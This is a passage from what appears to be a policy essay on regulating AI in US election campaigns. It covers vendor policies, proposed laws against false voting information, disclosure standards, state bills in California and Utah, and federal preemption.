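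These tests have limited relevance to campaigns, because the researchers acted as anonymous users who wanted evidence of fraud, which few campaigns would request, and didn't test any campaign's chatbot. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a company's policy as a safeguard in itself. OpenAI's rule applied in one version of ChatGPT but not in another, and Meta AI stopped refusing within six months. A campaign that chose its tools based on their behavior in April would have needed to check them again in October. OpenAI's improvement also shows that a company can tighten its product fairly quickly when it wants to.

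It is harder to predict whether companies will want to. Before the 2024 election, many of them signed an accord in Munich promising to protect elections from AI. Norden told Hendrix that the accord's website seemed to have disappeared and that he knew of no recent reporting on the companies' progress. He thinks the change in the political climate freed them from pressure to keep their promises. Like the campaigns' rules, the promises are weak because those who make them can stop keeping them.

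### Laws against deception by any means

Gardner and Cleland want legislators to punish certain kinds of deception, whatever tool produced them. Their general principle is that using AI should not change whether conduct is lawful. Their proposed laws would cover lies about when, where and how to vote, impersonation of candidates or election officials, fake endorsements, and hiding who paid for a message. The laws would apply shortly before an election, mainly to campaigns, political committees and paid consultants, and would protect satire and news reporting.

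Narrow rules against false statements about voting procedures have a better chance in court than a broad ban on deepfakes. The court that struck down California's law suggested that such rules could be constitutional.

The proposal covers the kind of false information a chatbot might give voters, but it would almost never penalize the campaign. Like many existing laws, it would punish only people who know the information is false, and Gardner and Cleland would also require an intent to deceive voters or keep them from voting. A campaign whose chatbot names last year's polling place usually meets neither condition. These conditions sensibly protect people who misremember a deadline from prosecution, but they work badly for software that can repeat the same mistake to hundreds of voters while no one at the campaign is paying attention.

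Legislators could deal with this by adding a duty to correct. A campaign that learns it has sent voters false information about voting would have to write to them again within a day, or sooner if the polls were about to close. Staying silent would then be deliberate, which is much closer to the intent that Gardner and Cleland want. A campaign could avoid the duty by never reading its logs, so the law would also have to require some checking. No proposal from 2026 seems to include this.

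Even deliberate deception can be hard to punish under general laws, as Gardner and Cleland acknowledge. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice urged them to stay home from the primary. The state charged the consultant behind the calls under its existing laws against voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him in June 2025, after his lawyers argued that the national party hadn't sanctioned the primary and that Biden wasn't a declared candidate on the ballot. But the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under its caller-ID rules. A fine from an agency that already regulates phone calls may be a more realistic way to enforce rules on campaign texts than a criminal trial.

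### A common standard for disclosure

Divya Sridhar's October column in Campaigns & Elections addresses two problems: state laws differ, and information about an ad's sponsor or use of AI can get lost as the ad passes between agencies and platforms. Sridhar proposes a voluntary baseline for the whole industry, built on the Digital Advertising Alliance's principles for political ads. It would cover who paid for an ad, what AI changed, where the material came from, and how long companies keep records. A purple icon on the ad could lead viewers to the details. She presents the baseline as a supplement to the law.

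BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs industry self-regulation schemes, already monitors compliance with the baseline and can refer cases to government agencies. Sridhar, who recommends the service, has worked on privacy there. Unlike a campaign, the organization will still exist after the election, and a referral is a more serious threat than losing a membership. But the scheme covers advertising, so it would not correct a wrong polling place in a private text unless it were extended to conversations. Its rule on durable records would be just as useful for chatbots.

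### The view from a state regulator

Adam Silver chairs California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's campaign rules, including its AI disclaimer. In an interview by Greenwood (2026), in *Q&A*, he said that AI is not inherently bad, but that when a campaign uses it to deceive people, as it might once have used Photoshop, the public should get the disclosure it would expect. He also said the commission is somewhat constrained because it must follow the legislature's intent. It worked with campaign consultants and political lawyers to find a version of the disclaimer that they could apply fairly easily.

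Silver was unusually open about the drawback of the rule he enforces. He had read the AAPC's research on how disclaimers change the way voters interpret an ad, and said it showed that such rules affect speech, because the disclaimer comes between the campaign and the voter. The rule may still be justified, because a required label at least puts the same burden on every campaign that obeys the law, while a voluntary one burdens only honest campaigns. A permanent commission can also pursue a complaint after the campaign has closed. But a disclaimer tells voters only that a campaign used AI, and wouldn't correct a chatbot's wrong answer about a polling place.

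### Wider limits in California, Utah and Congress

Some legislators want to go further. The Spokesman-Review reported in August that California lawmakers were trying to regulate the AI-generated content flooding campaigns. Rikard-Bell (2026) reported in *It's too late for the midterms, but Utah lawmakers want AI out of elections* that Utah legislators were looking to the 2027 session to limit how campaigns use AI.

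A broad limit could cover uses that the deepfake laws miss. Whether it would cover chatbots depends mostly on how legislators define AI content. A bill with North Dakota's exemption for AI-generated text would not cover texting chatbots. A law that included text would still have to specify what the campaign must do. A notice requirement would not prevent wrong answers, but a rule that AI systems may answer voting questions only with a link to the election office would prevent most of them. That rule would also restrict far less speech than a ban on AI in campaigns.

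The main federal bill on the subject wouldn't help with chatbots. The Protect Elections From Deceptive AI Act would ban the distribution of materially deceptive AI audio, images or video about federal candidates, according to Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The ban wouldn't cover a text message that gives the wrong address. OpenAI supports this bill and another that would have the federal Election Assistance Commission write voluntary guidelines on AI for election offices. OpenAI gives up little by supporting them, since, as Bernard notes, neither bill appears to put any burden on the AI companies whose models produce the media.

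### Federal pressure on state laws

Congress can also override any new state law, which lawyers call preemption, and much of the AI industry wants it to do so. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that AI companies and their backers were putting hundreds of millions of dollars into the midterms through super PACs. These groups wanted to replace state rules with a single national framework and to defeat lawmakers who push for tougher rules. The best known, Leading the Future, received money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

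In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Most of the deepfake laws that courts had blocked by November 2026 lost on free speech grounds, but California's AB 2655, which covered large platforms, lost because it conflicted with Section 230, an existing federal statute.

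But federal pressure can work without a lawsuit. A Utah bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, would have regulated the most advanced AI models. It died in the state Senate in 2026 after a letter from the administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill was not about elections, and the administration may care much less about campaign chatbots. Still, Utah's legislators will remember that letter when they take up AI in campaigns. They may also remember that Fiefia later unseated a senator from his own party.

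A federal law that overrode state regulation of AI would threaten rules that single out the technology, such as California's disclaimer requirement and any that Utah passes, unless Congress made an exception for elections. Gardner and Cleland's approach would be much safer, because a law against false voting information isn't an AI law. So would a duty to correct that information, if it applied equally to texts from volunteers and chatbots. Vendor contracts and party rules should be safer still, since they don't depend on state AI laws.
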